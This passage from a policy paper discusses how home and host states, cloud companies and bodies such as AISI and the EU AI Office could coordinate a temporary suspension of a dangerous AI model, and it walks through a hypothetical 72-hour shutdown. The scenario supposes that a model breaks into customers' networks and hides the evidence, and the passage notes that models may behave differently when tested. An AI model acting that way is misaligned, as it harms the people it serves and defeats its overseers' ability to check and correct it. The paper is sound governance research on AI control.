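Host states could base a new statute on either recognition or support measures. Recognition might suit an insolvent developer, whose creditors need to know who is in charge. A support measure is simpler for a halt, because nobody has to decide who owns the weights.

A statute of this kind could work in five steps:

1. The home authority asks for help and certifies that it has suspended the model in its own territory.
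2. A minister orders the people who run the local machines, or hold part of the key, to suspend the model and preserve the files.
3. The order expires after 72 hours unless the minister has seen evidence of the danger and renews it.
4. The minister can refuse if the evidence is missing, the home state is still using the model, or the host would lose an essential service without a substitute.
5. A court can review the order afterwards, and the host government compensates the data center for its costs.

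Contracts could prepare the same steps without waiting for a parliament to pass a law. A cloud company would agree in advance to suspend the model if both the home authority and the company's own government instruct it to. Requiring both instructions ensures that the company never has to choose between the contract and local law. The American government could demand such terms when it licenses exports of advanced chips to sites like the one in the UAE. The clause would be weakest there, because the government owns the company that would sign it and might want the company to break it.

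#### A plan that a bad government could use

A president could use a ready-made plan to punish a developer in the name of safety. He would already have a list of the company's machines, and officials who had practiced taking control of them. The statute can reduce this danger by allowing only a temporary suspension and giving the home state no shares in the company or working copy of the model. A judge in the home state should also have to confirm the takeover within days. The host state's right to refuse and the half of the key kept in London would stop the president from loading the model on new machines for his own purposes.

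These protections would not help much inside the United States, where the president could use the domestic part of the plan and ignore the rest. But having no plan offers little protection either, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. The objection is more serious in a country whose courts cannot restrain the government, and hosts should probably refuse to prepare a joint takeover plan with such a country.

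### What already exists

**The network of AI institutes.** Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance on testing models.

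That work could make a safety claim easier to believe, because hosts would already have agreed on how to run the tests. But the network does scientific work and has no emergency role or authority over developers. Neither Norway nor the UAE is a member. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, says the center will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The national institutes have similar gaps. Germany decided in June 2026 to create one, but *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) notes that the government had not yet decided what happens when the institute's researchers find a serious risk.

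**The EU AI Office**, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and developers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents to it. The Commission can withdraw a model, which is a stronger power than any the other bodies have. The office could represent the EU in a CMG, but it could not run a takeover, and national security remains each member state's responsibility.

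The Commission does not seem eager for a new institution. In October, about 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee containment standards and a registry of serious incidents. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

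**The US-China channel.** In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The channel was still being developed in mid-November. It would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). The two governments also planned to exchange methods for testing models.

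Such a channel could let Washington warn Beijing that stolen weights were running on Chinese machines, or explain that a sudden shutdown was not preparation for an attack. China would have no duty to act on a warning. Lee and Hedlin add that the two governments may not know what to report. No American federal law specifically requires developers to report safety incidents, and several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI. A new White House task force said in October that American developers must report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Lee and Hedlin point out that the task force is not a regulator.

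In April 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which set the banking standard, was collecting information from its members about the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Wilkinson and colleagues suggest extending the Board's crisis arrangements to financial shocks that AI causes. The Board could teach officials who oversee AI how to run a CMG, but its members supervise banks and have no power over an AI developer.

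None of these bodies has both knowledge of a developer's systems and the power to act on its property. An agreement between the United States and Britain about one developer would probably be the easiest place to begin, because AISI already tests American models. Norway and the UAE would have to join before the agreement covered all of Tamarack's machines.

### The first 72 hours

Suppose Congress has passed a law that lets the president install an administrator at a developer whose model threatens lives. At 6 pm on a Friday in Washington, officials conclude that Tamarack's model has been breaking into its customers' networks and hiding the evidence. It is 11 pm in London, midnight in Oslo and 3 am on Saturday in Abu Dhabi.

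#### Without a group

The administrator reaches the San Francisco office in the second hour and orders all three sites to shut down. Tamarack's lawyers want to read the order before the engineers comply, and in the third hour a reporter publishes the news. If the engineers had obeyed at once, the sites might have shut down within minutes, and a CMG could hardly have done better.

In hour 4, the night manager of the Emirati data center calls a government official, who tells him to cut the site's outside connection. The shutdown command goes out in hour 5. The machines in Texas and Norway stop, while those in the UAE keep running the model for local customers.

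By hour 9, it is Saturday morning in London. A British minister, who learned of the takeover from the news, forbids the London staff to send their half of the key abroad. Without it, no one can reload the model, which suits the Americans, but their investigators also can't open a stored copy to find out what the model did.

In hour 14, the cloud company prepares to delete the copy in Norway, as the administrator has asked. But Norwegian police, who are investigating a break-in at a power company, order the data center to preserve the same disks, so the local manager cannot comply with both.

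In hour 20, American diplomats ask the UAE to switch the model off. Emirati officials want to see the evidence, but most of it is classified and nobody has permission to share it. They begin to suspect that Washington wants the model for itself, and by hour 40 their engineers are trying to copy the weights out of memory.

At hour 72, the model is still running in the UAE. Hospitals in Norway and Britain have lost a service they used every day, and Tamarack's London employees do not know who will pay them.

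#### With a group

An American duty officer notifies London, Oslo and Abu Dhabi in hour 0, as the administrator enters the San Francisco office. Tamarack's lawyers reviewed a draft of the order months ago, so the engineers send the shutdown command within the hour. Norway's duty officer tells the data center to stop the model and preserve the disks. In Abu Dhabi, the duty officer has to wake someone who can instruct the Emirati company. If nobody answers, the company's night manager may see the command as an attack and cut the connection, with the same result as before.

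By hour 6, Tamarack has moved the hospitals on its list to an older model. AISI has to check whether the older model has the same flaw. If it does, the hospitals will have to manage without either model.

The Americans deliver their evidence by hour 12. San Francisco and London then supply their halves of the key to load the Norwegian copy on one isolated machine. British and Norwegian specialists repeat the tests there, and American engineers watch to make sure that nobody copies the decrypted weights. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently during a test, so the specialists could still reach the wrong answer.

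If a host disputes the findings, the three experts report by hour 60. Each host then decides whether to renew its suspension. Britain and Norway would probably renew theirs if their own specialists had seen the danger. Britain can also refuse further use of its half of the key unless inspections show that the American army has stopped using the model.

The UAE has better reasons to cooperate in this version, since it has seen the evidence and its hospitals have a substitute. If its government wants the model badly enough to override those reasons, it can still disconnect the site in the first minute. Belonging to the group would make this easier, because the UAE's engineers would have learned in the rehearsals how the shutdown command reaches the machines.
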